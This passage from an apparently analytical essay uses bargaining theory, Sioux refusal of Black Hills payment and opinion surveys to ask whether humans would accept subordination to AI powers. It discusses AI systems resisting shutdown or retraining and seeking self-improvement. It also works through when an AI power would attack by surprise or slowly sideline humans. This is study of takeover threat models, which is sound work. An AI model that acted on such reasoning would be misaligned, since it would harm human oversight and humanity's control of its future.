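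Although the Sioux refuse payment for the Black Hills, they have been willing to buy land in the area. In 2012 several tribes bought about 1,900 acres around Pe' Sla, a sacred site in the Hills. In 2024 a Lakota youth organisation bought almost 40 acres beside Bear Butte, which is also sacred. Fortune (2024) reported that the organisation's director, Julie Garreau, gave the refusal of the 1980 award as part of the background. These buyers evidently did not think that paying for land they regarded as stolen meant conceding that the seller had owned it.

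Leaders do accept some benefits connected with the Hills. In March 2026 tribes made an agreement with the federal government to help care for the Black Elk Wilderness. Wayne Boyd, the treasurer of the Rosebud Sioux Tribe, said "we welcome the jobs and opportunity for our kids", according to Native News Online's *Native News Weekly* (2026). The tribes gained work and influence there without having to approve the loss of the Hills in 1877.

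### Refusing without fighting

People can refuse a settlement without fighting over it, and the running example can show when they will do so. Suppose again that an AI power leaves humans a share of 0.2 without asking for a signature, but now sets aside another 0.08 that they can collect only by signing. Let c, the loss from consenting, be 0.1.

| What humans do | What it is worth to them |
|---|---|
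| Sign and collect the extra share | 0.28 − 0.1 = 0.18 |
| Live under the terms without signing | 0.2 |
| Fight | 0.08 |

They leave the extra share uncollected and stay at peace. A larger payment might persuade them to sign, but the AI side already has what it wants and will not concede more than 0.28. This can last as long as neither side has a reason to change it.

The Sioux have been in roughly this position since 1980. They have refused a payment that has grown for more than four decades, and the United States has kept the land without their consent.

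The Sioux stayed at peace mostly because they were too weak to fight. They had fought when they had some prospect of success, winning a good treaty in 1868 and a famous battle in 1876. After 1877 they had few weapons and no realistic hope of expelling the settlers, and in 1890 the army killed more than 200 Lakota at Wounded Knee, on Pine Ridge. When they formally refused payment, a century after the defeat, they were deciding whether to accept money for an old loss. A people whose land or independence was under immediate threat might be readier to fight, as the Sioux were before 1877.

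The dispute has not always been peaceful. In 1973, before the award, armed activists occupied Wounded Knee for 71 days, and their demands included respect for the treaties. They were not trying to take the Hills by force, but the occupation shows that people who cannot win a war may still take up arms to draw attention to a claim.

Courts and politics probably do more to keep the claim alive than to keep the peace. Between 1877 and 1920 the Sioux had no legal way to pursue the claim, yet they did not go back to war for the Hills. They formed an association that met every year to study the treaty and prepare a case. Once Congress let them sue, they had a reason to keep preparing, and the 1978 waiver revived an argument they had already lost. They still use the courts. In May 2026 nine tribes sued the US Forest Service for approving exploratory graphite drilling near Pe' Sla (O'Brien 2026,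 *Nine Native American tribes sue US Forest Service over approval of drilling*).

Two features of the American case make it easier for the tribes to keep refusing. The federal government still owns much of the Hills, so Congress could return a large area without evicting anyone. The award also stays in the account and earns interest, so a tribe that declines it now can accept it later, although members who die in the meantime get nothing. If the offer had expired in 1981, the tribes would have faced a harder choice, and more of their members might have pressed them to take the money.

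The United States could also leave the matter open because it already had the land, needed no signature to keep it, and faced little threat to its possession from the Sioux. In 1876, when it wanted a signature, it used hunger to get one. A stronger party has less reason to punish a refusal when it doesn't need the weaker side's approval, so the people most determined to refuse may be safest in that situation.

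## Surveys: do people treat human control over AI as non-negotiable?

Nobody has offered humanity terms for living under AI, as the United States offered the Sioux money for the Black Hills, so the most direct evidence of how people would answer comes from surveys. Large majorities say they want AI to stay under human control, but they may hold this view with very different degrees of firmness:

- Dislike: people would rather have humans decide, but would accept AI rule if it made them enough better off.
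- Moral opposition: people think AI rule is wrong, which makes them harder to persuade, but they might still accept it to avoid something worse.
- Absolute refusal: people reject AI rule no matter how great the benefits.

Human control over AI is a sacred value only for people who would refuse to give it up whatever they got in return. No survey seems to have asked people whether they would refuse to give up human sovereignty to AI whatever the terms. Existing surveys ask related questions, such as whether companies should build superintelligence or whether an AI should sentence criminals.

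### Control and superintelligence

In June 2026, 86% of 1,007 likely US voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). At least 82% agreed with each of the survey's three statements about human control. The off-switch statement didn't mention anything voters would have to give up, so agreeing with it was easy. The institute also asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

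In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about as many said the same of protecting workers. Few people would refuse every possible compromise over jobs, so calling something very important is weak evidence that people hold it sacred.

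Polls about superintelligence let people say "never". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban on developing it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the ban could end once scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. A person could therefore sign the statement without opposing superintelligence under all conditions.

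The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults that first described superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% thought companies should never develop it, 34% would allow it only after confirmation that humans could control it and make it safe, and 16% would let companies develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible. Only 17% said "never" for "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled humans, according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

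The best sign of absolute refusal in the poll is that 30% chose "never" when they could have chosen "only once it is safe". But some of them may have thought that nobody could ever confirm that such a system was safe, and the pollsters did not ask whether a large enough benefit would change their minds. The share who absolutely refuse AI rule could also be higher than 30%, because someone might be happy for companies to build a safe, controllable superhuman AI and still refuse to live under one that humans did not control.

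Bryson Gillette also asked people to rate reasons for and against building superhuman AI. About as many people called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to build it (65%) as said this about the possible extinction of humanity (66%). But the rating scale probably confused some of them, because 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to build it. Many of these people may have meant only that extinction would be bad. Concern about replacing human decisions was higher among people who knew more about what AI can already do (75%) than among those who knew least (49%).

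### After the summer of 2026

Several organisations polled Americans in September 2026, after a summer of AI security incidents and warnings about rogue AI agents. Support for stopping AI development depended heavily on what the pollsters proposed to stop. Very few of the 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to stop AI completely. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters in a Data for Progress poll backed a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI until a regulator had set rules and ban superintelligence that could resist being shut down.

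Bryson Gillette also polled again, surveying 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% expected humans to have little or no control over it. The question differed from the one in 2025, so we can't tell from the two polls whether the incidents had hardened opinion. Quinnipiac University did repeat a question from March and found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the earlier poll.

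It is also unclear whether people want to restrain AI itself or the humans who use it. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who wants "human control" because they distrust these companies may not object to AI authority itself, and might prefer it to rule by the companies' owners.

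### Moral opposition

The Sentience Institute has surveyed Americans' moral views of AI since 2021 in a series called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). Across one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 responses in all, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings. Yet 71% agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, and 38% supported giving them legal rights. People can apparently want to prevent sentient AI from existing and still feel they would owe it something, which may matter if an AI power ever asks humans to recognise its claims.

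People can support a ban without judging AI immoral, and fewer people condemn AI than want to restrict it. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* (2025) reports that 36% of 1,000 Americans leaned towards calling AI immoral, including 8% who called it extremely immoral, while 39% thought it neither moral nor immoral.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, comes closer to separating absolute refusal from ordinary dislike. The researchers asked people who opposed a use of AI whether they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. For three of the four uses studied (AI-generated art, AI companionship and AI in the law), most opponents would object regardless of the risks or benefits. Another version of the abstract adds that most participants did not oppose AI, so these absolute opponents were generally a minority of all participants.

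Some of this opposition affected what people did. The researchers later gave earlier participants a task in which using AI would help them. An increase of one standard deviation in how strongly people had moralised AI was associated with a 42% drop in their use of it. They gave up a real benefit, which few surveys can show, though it was surely small. None of the four uses gave AI the final say over a country.

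Two other surveys used questions that sound absolute but do not test whether people would trade away human control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured "principled opposition" to autonomous weapons in nine countries, partly by asking whether machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The questions did not vary what the weapons would achieve, so someone who agreed might still accept a weapon that saved enough civilians. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI were proven more accurate. Adding a human reader need not leave the patient worse off, so people could want both the AI and the human.

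The survey question closest to asking whether human control is non-negotiable comes from the Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's worldwide surveys about AI. In the ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 65.8% said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans, and 70.6% said that it should never set a criminal sentence. Many participants agreed with the explanation that humans should decide because "we humans are the ones affected" and the AI is not.

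Many of these participants may have felt more than dislike for AI lawmaking, since they rejected it despite a benefit. But that benefit, accuracy, is rather abstract. Nobody asked them whether they would still say "never" if AI rule would end poverty, or if the alternative were a war that humans would probably lose. Baron and Leshner's students could often think of a sufficient benefit once an interviewer asked them to.

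### Trusting AI over politicians

Other findings from the same organisation seem to suggest the opposite. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In the ninth round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives could. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports nearly 38% for an earlier round.

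You can think someone would decide better than you and still not want them to decide for you. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked how people would most like their communities to make decisions, 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf and 8.4% wanted another human to. About half wanted an AI to explain the issues while they decided for themselves. This suggests that people mostly object to anyone deciding for them, and care less about whether it is a machine. A subordinate settlement would violate that preference, but so does much of ordinary politics, which people tolerate.

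Willingness to delegate looks greater in a poll of younger Americans. Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 in the autumn of 2025. It reminded them that many Americans were unhappy with politicians, then asked whether, if AI kept improving, they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most public policy. The Heartland Institute (2025), a conservative think tank, published the answers:

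| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly support | 20% |
| Somewhat support | 21% |
| Somewhat oppose | 15% |
| Strongly oppose | 34% |
| Not sure | 10% |

In *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025), 35% of young voters said they would let an AI control all of the world's largest militaries to reduce war casualties, while 56% were opposed, including 40% of the whole sample who were strongly opposed. Giving up control of the armed forces comes close to giving up sovereignty.

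Rasmussen Reports conducted the poll with a website called StoppingSocialism.com, which may have wanted alarming answers, and the reminder about politicians probably raised support. Still, people who would refuse AI government whatever they were offered should be among those who strongly opposed it, so they would make up at most about a third of this sample. That is well below the two-thirds who told the Global Dialogues that AI should never decide the rules. The samples differ, but so do the questions, since supporting AI government in the Rasmussen poll sounds like a protest against politicians, while the Global Dialogues answer sounds like a statement of principle.

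Support for human oversight may also be growing as people see more of AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two survey waves and finds that in most scenarios, far fewer people in the later wave wanted AI to decide with humans only able to intervene.

### How far countries differ

Most of these polls covered only the United States, so they are weak evidence about humanity as a whole. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. Social Europe describes Europeans in a more recent survey as pragmatic, saying they use AI, recognise its benefits and demand rules.

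The Global Dialogues cover many more countries, but their results cannot be used to rank those countries. The organisers recruit online through Prolific, and 67% of the ninth round's participants were under 35. The recruitment method can affect answers to questions like these. The Sentience Institute found significant differences between Prolific participants and a sample from the polling company Ipsos on some of its AIMS questions.

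Differences between countries could matter a great deal in bargaining because an AI power would negotiate with governments. A few governments whose citizens refused absolutely might block a settlement that the rest of the world would accept, though nobody yet knows which countries those would be.

### The survival of the species, and replacement by AI

People might hold the survival of humanity sacred as well as human control, and psychologists have tested how much people care about the end of the species apart from the deaths it would involve. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked this majority which step was worse, from nobody to 80% or from 80%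 to 100%.

Anyone who held the survival of the species sacred above all else should choose the step to 100%, because only that step ends the species. Of those who answered this question, 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans chose it. The rest seem to have judged by the number of deaths. But they may hold individual lives sacred too. If so, they faced a tragic trade-off, and their answer doesn't show that the species means little to them.

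The answers changed when the researchers said that survivors would go on to a long future better than today in every way, with 77% of the British and 67% of the Americans judging the step to extinction to be worse. People who held the survival of the species sacred under any conditions would not need this promise to give that answer. Many people therefore seem to value survival partly for the life it makes possible, which might make survival on an AI power's terms less attractive to them.

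*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found similar views in the United States and China. Across three surveys, 66% to 70% of participants thought human extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, 21% to 27% thought it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% thought it good. In one American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. In another, people ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Palestinians had likewise called sovereignty sacred but ranked it last.

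Some people would welcome a successor species. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a small but growing movement of "AI successionists", some of whom oppose any harm to humans but are open to digital beings eventually replacing them. No poll seems to have asked the public directly whether they would mind being replaced this way if nobody suffered.

Two studies offer indirect evidence. Schubert and colleagues told some participants that the catastrophe would leave people unable to have children instead of killing them. The share of British participants who thought the step to 100% was worse then rose to 47%. The share of Americans rose less, to 29%, and that increase was not statistically significant. Coleman and colleagues found that people thought painful extinction worse than painless extinction, but on average still thought painless extinction bad. People might therefore object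 to a peaceful replacement by AI, but neither study included a successor, and some people might think of advanced AIs as humanity's descendants.

### An experiment on sovereignty and AI

Researchers at Cologne and Harvard registered a related experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on delegating consequential decisions to AI. An experiment on sovereignty would have to ask about giving up the final say permanently. It could adapt the design used in the West Bank and Gaza, which compared a deal on its own, the same deal with money added, and the same deal with a symbolic concession added.

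A week or more beforehand, participants would say whether humans should ever give AI the final say over their affairs. The strictest answer would be "never, no matter how great the benefits or losses". The researchers would ask those who chose it to think of a benefit or danger that might change their minds, as Baron and Leshner did, and would count separately those who thought of one. They would ask the same questions about the survival of the species, because the two values, survival and human control, may conflict.

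Each participant would later read one of four deals:

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Bare | Humans keep a fifth of the Earth's land and govern themselves there. AI powers have the final say over the rest, and over energy, weapons and scientific research everywhere. |
| Small payment | The bare deal, and the AI powers pay every adult $150 a year for life |
| Large payment | The bare deal, and the AI powers pay every adult $50,000 a year for life |
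| Symbolic | The bare deal, and the AI powers publicly apologise and declare that they rule by strength, without any right to do so |

The small payment is close to what the settlers' deal was worth to each Israeli, while the large one would transform most people's lives. Participants would rate their anger and say whether they would vote for the deal and whether they would support violent resistance to it.

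Two other features would vary at random. The chance that humans would win a war would be one in two, one in ten or one in a hundred, as in the bargaining model. Half the participants would read that the deal needed their approval in a referendum, and the rest would read that the AI powers were imposing it without asking. Everyone would read that rival AI powers had guaranteed the terms, and would say how likely they thought the promise was to hold. Without this question, the researchers could not tell whether people rejected the deal because it insulted them or because they distrusted it, since an enormous payment might look like a trick.

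| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Payments make absolutists angrier and other people less angry, and the apology calms absolutists | Strong evidence of a sacred value |
| Most absolutists accept the large payment | Evidence against, because "never" meant that nobody had offered enough |
| Payments make everyone angrier and less confident that the terms will hold | Evidence of distrust, which could hide a sacred value |
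| Absolutists refuse at even odds but accept at one in a hundred | A value on the outcome, and a finite one |
| Absolutists vote against the deal at any odds, but would live under the same terms if the AI powers imposed them | A value on consent |

If 30% of participants were absolutists, the share that said "never" to superhuman AI in 2025, a sample of about 2,700 would put 200 absolutists in each version. That would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in anger between two versions. If only 14% were absolutists, as in the Iranian experiment on nuclear energy, the researchers would need about 5,700 people. They should publish their predictions in advance, use two-sided tests, and repeat the study in several countries with nationally representative samples.

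The wars and deals would still be hypothetical, so it would help to end with a small real choice, such as offering participants $20 to sign a statement accepting AI authority over humans. Signing would have no practical effect, so a person who cared only about the outcome could take the money. People who valued consent should turn it down, but refusing $20 would be weak evidence that they would refuse safety, and even weaker evidence that they would fight.

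## What AI actors might offer, and what refusal would lead to

The deal in that proposed experiment is one of many an AI power might offer, and an AI power might do better by offering nothing. Bargaining theory does not predict which terms an AI power would choose. A few scholars have used the theory to study whether humans and AI would reach a deal at all.

### Bargaining theory applied to AI

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein 2025) uses the same model as the running example. The model favours peace, but Goldstein argues that information failures, power shifts and missing focal points still make a war between humans and AI fairly likely.

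Information failures happen when the two sides disagree about who would win. Nobody can convert an AI system's test score into its odds in a war, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many will assume that AI systems can only be docile tools.

Overconfidence does more harm when people also hold sovereignty sacred. In the running example, where both sides put the human chance of winning at 0.1, humans would reject every bargain only if they valued sovereignty above 2. If humans put their chance at 0.25 instead, war is worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 to them. The AI side's best offer is 0.28, which leaves 0.08 to make up for lost sovereignty, so humans would reject every bargain if they valued sovereignty above 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32.

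Power shifts are changes in each side's chance of winning. AI progress could cause them, since AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and AI systems may come to speed up AI research. In Powell's model, the side whose chances are falling has a reason to fight early. Goldstein adds that the rising side may strike first because it expects this. Some bargains would themselves shift power. Letting AI systems improve themselves a little would make them a little stronger, so Goldstein thinks that "no obvious compromise is possible" over self-improvement, and he expects similar trouble over an off switch. He treats these issues as hard to divide for strategic reasons. People might also hold them sacred, in which case a better guarantee of safety would not settle them.

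A focal point is a solution that stands out, so each side expects the other to choose it. For example, people trying to pick the same number above zero without talking tend to choose 1. In war, rivers, borders and the line between soldiers and civilians similarly help both sides limit the fighting. Finland and the Soviet Union ended their war in 1940 by drawing a new border. AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians of their own, so humans who refused a settlement in the hope of a similar peace might find no obvious point at which both sides would stop fighting.

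Goldstein assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, and he does not account for sacred values. He calls the rationality assumption a worst case because war could follow even if both sides chose their best strategy. But people with sacred values could refuse a deal even if they knew the odds, trusted the promise and could see where to draw the line, so his worst case leaves out one way war could start.

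He also limits his model to AI systems about as powerful as humanity, because a much stronger system would lose almost nothing in defeating humans, just as people lose almost nothing when they step on an ant-hill. Such a system would be very unlikely to make an offer if humans were its only concern. But if several AI powers were watching one another, a war against humans would still weaken whichever of them fought it, so d could stay well above zero.

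### Trade, law and the colonial objection

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib also propose a remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026). They start from current law, under which companies own their AI systems and may switch them off or retrain them. A capable AI system with goals of its own would have reason to resist, and people would have reason to act before it could. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would gain from peace.

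One proposal would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. A contract in which humans and AIs promised only not to destroy each other would be useless, because the victim of a breach would not survive to sue. Many small exchanges, such as computing power for a cancer cure, would give both sides more to lose from a war. Such trade might also avoid conflict with sacred values, since each exchange is routine and none requires humans to give up their sovereignty.

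Humans would need to keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who could file her own return in half an hour but bills $1,000 an hour, so she saves $200 by paying an accountant $300 to do it. An AI system short of computer chips might hire humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, because humans do not need chips to live. If it were short of energy instead, which humans do need, it would have reason to seize the power supply and let them starve.

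Optimists apply similar reasoning to AI systems that humans cannot control. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that an AGI whose goals differed from its makers' would be more likely to cooperate with humans or avoid them than to subjugate them. Other optimists add that conquest is wasteful and risky, and that weak humans would not be enough of a threat to be worth removing. On this view, AI systems would also want secure property rights, because newer systems will one day overtake them too, and the laws protecting their wealth would also protect people's savings and pensions.

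Critics answer with the history of European colonisation. The colonial powers fought one another repeatedly but still divided up Africa, and an indigenous leader who relied on their rivalry or their laws for protection would have made a disastrous mistake. Optimists reply that colonisers and the people they conquered had separate legal systems, whereas AI systems would start out inside human ones. The Black Hills case suggests that shared courts give the weaker side only limited protection, since the Sioux waited 103 years for an award of money and did not get the land back.

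The two camps also differ on how easily AI systems could win. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk assume AI systems that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI system's choice is much more complicated. Offers of a settlement therefore seem most likely while AI powers are stronger than humans but could not win easily.

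### Four arrangements

An AI power that preferred not to conquer humans could deal with them in several ways. The last arrangement in the table involves no offer.

| Arrangement | What humans lose | Does anyone ask for consent? | Kind of choice | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reserved territory with self-rule | Sovereignty over Earth | Probably, in a treaty | Tragic if the alternative is war, taboo if payment is the main attraction | Finland in 1940 |
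| Income and safety, with no say over the future | Control of their future | Only if the AI power wants a signature | Taboo | The Black Hills award |
| Shared institutions with an AI majority | Sovereignty over Earth, then control of their future | Once, at the start | Tragic for people who hold both equality and human rule sacred | Northern Ireland since 1998 |
| No offer, while influence drains away | Control of their future, then perhaps survival | No | Neither, since people make only routine choices | Ireland from 1933 to 1949, with humans in Britain's place |

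### A reserved territory

Suppose humans kept a fifth of the Earth's land and governed themselves there. That is about the area of Africa, and eight billion people would live in it at roughly the population density of the United Kingdom. Most of them would have to move, and many would leave behind homelands and holy places they hold sacred for reasons unconnected with AI. The plan would uproot billions of people, compared with the more than 400,000 Finland had to resettle.

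An AI power would need more human cooperation for a reserve than for the other arrangements, because armies would have to withdraw and people would have to leave. It would therefore have a reason to want a treaty. It could make the treaty easier to accept by requiring humans to withdraw but not to recognise its claim to the land. Ukrainians, for example, object less to a frozen front line than to recognising land as Russian. But they object most to handing over land they still hold, and a reserve would require humans to hand over most of the planet.

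Goldstein suggests the reverse arrangement, in which humans voluntarily create a state for AI systems in a place such as Antarctica. Its border would give both sides a focal point, and nobody would have to leave home. Someone who held human sovereignty over the whole Earth sacred would still lose it, but people might mind much less, since Baron and Leshner found that refusals weakened when the harm was smaller. Humans could make this offer only while they still controlled Antarctica.

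### Income without a say

An AI power could leave people where they are, keep them safe and pay every adult a generous income while making all the decisions about energy, weapons and research. Countries could keep their flags and parliaments, and the species would survive. This offer is the clearest taboo trade-off of the four because it exchanges freedom for money, so the backfire effect is most likely here. Stressing safety instead of money might not help, since absolutist settlers in the West Bank also reacted badly when the incentive was a life without war.

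Refusal would depend largely on whether people had to sign for the money. If they did, those who valued consent might leave it uncollected, as the Sioux tribes have. If it arrived like a pension, with no conditions, nobody would have to renounce anything. Some people would still refuse it because they would think spending it implied acceptance of the settlement.

Income could also weaken people's influence even if nobody bargained over it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. If a state paid everyone out of taxes on AI profits, it would no longer depend on the people who relied on it for income.

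### Shared institutions

Goldstein also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, partly because democracies almost never go to war with one another. If AI systems became citizens of existing countries, humans would keep their votes but might soon be a minority. Salib and Goldstein make no firm prediction about political rights for AI systems, but they oppose giving them a right to reproduce, because AI systems can copy themselves easily and could quickly outnumber humans by orders of magnitude. A million AI citizens doubling in number every month would pass eight billion after 13 months.

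Humans would probably consent once, when they adopted the constitution, and could lose any vote after that. Some people hold both human rule and equal rights sacred, and for them the choice would be tragic. Most Americans in the AIMS surveys agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect. People who think of AI systems as tools would see no such conflict, and would see an offer of prosperity in return for AI votes as a bribe.

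Unionists in Northern Ireland accepted a similar position when they agreed to a rule under which a majority could one day vote them out of the United Kingdom. The losers of a border poll could campaign for another, but a human minority could not hope to outvote AIs that increased their numbers by copying themselves. A constitution could guarantee humans a share of seats, or a veto over some subjects. A veto over weapons or self-improvement would give humans real control, so an AI power would be reluctant to grant it.

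### No offer at all

The last arrangement could happen even if no AI system planned it or sought power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Votes and boycotts also help, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more.

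AI could gradually weaken the dependence of companies and governments on people. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that do not, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. As wages fall, people have less money to spend and so less influence over what the economy produces. Governments that no longer need people's taxes or military service have less reason to listen to them. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profits on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

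In relative disempowerment, the milder of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be richer than ever but make fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs, and humanity may not survive.

Elections could continue throughout. Nobody would ask people to give up their sovereignty, so nobody would face a taboo or tragic trade-off. People would make routine choices, such as whether to let an AI system draft a regulation. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder version to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more expressive than ever but have little influence in the states around them.

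Ireland's escape from the 1921 treaty also shows how a party can lose control in small steps. Britain did not go to war over any one of those steps, and humans might likewise never find a single loss big enough to resist. However, humans would be losing control over their own affairs, while Britain lost it over another country.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause or a disaster might make people notice how much influence they had already lost. They would then choose between accepting AI rule and trying to reverse it, and a sacred value attached to the outcome could lead some of them to fight.

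### Ways to avoid a refusal

AI powers could avoid many refusals by never asking for consent, since people who object only to giving it would have no reason to fight terms they aren't asked to approve. Imposing terms might also prevent a civil war like Ireland's, because no human government would have signed away what its opponents held sacred.

A signature is still useful to the stronger side, because a government that has agreed to terms can help enforce them. Germany wanted Danish police and officials to keep working, and Britain relied on Collins to clear the Four Courts. As an AI power gained robots and surveillance, it would need such help less and so have less reason to seek consent.

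An AI power that did want an agreement could offer survival instead of money. If the danger came from the AI power itself, the offer would just be a threat. Protection against rival AI powers could be a real benefit, and would give people a tragic choice between freedom and survival. But people might doubt the offer, because conquerors have used the same pretext, as Germany did in 1940 when it claimed to be protecting Denmark from Britain and France.

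It could also offer recognition, for example by declaring that it ruled by strength and had no right to do so. Renouncing something it wanted, such as self-improvement, would be more convincing. Israelis and Palestinians softened when the other side gave up something it valued. Goldstein expects AI systems to want to improve themselves whatever their other goals, so renouncing self-improvement would be a real loss to them. It would also make humans safer, so the concession would be more than symbolic.

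Any of these offers could fail simply because people expected the AI power to break its promises.

### When humans might strike first

Humans who expect to become subordinate might act while they are still strong rather than wait for an offer. The table uses invented numbers for three periods, over which the AI side grows stronger and humans can do less damage. Its last two rows use the bargaining model's conditions for refusal, which are d / (1 − p) for a value on the outcome and d for a value on consent.

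| | Humans ahead | AI side ahead | AI side dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI side wins (p) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Share that war destroys (d) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Most that the AI side will concede | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| No bargain if the value on the outcome exceeds | 0.57 | 0.33 | 2 |
| No bargain if the value on consent exceeds | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

With these numbers, a value on the outcome rules out bargains most easily in the middle period. By then a war would destroy much less than before, so peace would save less, but humans would still have a fair chance of winning. In the last period their chance is so small that fewer people would think it worth a war. If rival AI powers kept d at 0.1 in that period, the threshold would be 10 instead of 2.

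Looking ahead makes people readier to fight early. Suppose that humans in the first period expect rival AI powers to guarantee them a share of 0.5 in the last one, far more than the 0.03 in the table. Ignoring the years in between, fighting in the first period is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so people with no sacred value would wait. With a value s on the outcome, the comparison becomes:

- Fight now: 0.42 − 0.3s
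- Wait and become subordinate: 0.5 − s

Fighting is better when s is above 0.08 / 0.7, or about 0.11, so people who valued sovereignty at little more than a ninth of everything material in dispute would prefer a war. They might well sell their sovereignty if somebody offered enough, so a value doesn't have to be sacred to make an early strike attractive. People who valued only consent would still wait, because they could live on the 0.5 without signing anything.

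While companies own their AI systems, people can strike early by switching the systems off, retraining them or passing a law against building stronger ones, and most voters would call this regulation, not war. An AI system with goals of its own could have as much reason to resist these measures as an armed attack. Salib and Goldstein describe how its resistance might lead governments to try harder to shut it down, which could end in a violent conflict that neither side had planned.

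Several things make an early strike less likely than we would expect from the arithmetic. People who think of AI systems as docile tools will not expect to become subordinate. Those who expect it would have to persuade governments to give up the benefits of AI before anything had gone badly wrong, and each government would worry that others would keep using it. Striking would also become harder with time. Goldstein notes that data centres may be inside cities, so an attack on them could kill many civilians.

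### When an AI power expects refusal

The AI side may also act on what it expects. Making an offer could warn humans that the AI power was ready to fight, and so cost it the advantage of surprise. Suppose that in the middle period a surprise attack would raise its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.75. The attack would be worth 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 to it. If it offered humans 0.3 instead, it would get 0.7 if they accepted and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 if they refused and it then fought. If r is the chance that they refuse, the offer is worth:

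0.7 − 0.07r

This is less than 0.675 when r is above about 0.36. An AI power that put the chance of refusal above that would attack without making an offer, even if humans would have accepted one. Public vows that human sovereignty is not for sale could therefore be dangerous if AI powers believed them. The vows could also be useful if, as Sechser argues, a challenger who knows its target is determined has reason to ask for less. They would be most dangerous if they convinced an AI power that no offer would be good enough.

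If nobody interfered, the AI power could wait until the last period instead of attacking or making an early offer, and it would then need to concede at most 0.03. An AI power that expected refusal would usually do better by sidelining humans slowly than by fighting them. It would have less reason to wait if it expected humans to shut it down or a newer AI system to replace it. Salib and Goldstein's contracts could help here, since an AI system that earned something from trade each year would lose less by waiting.

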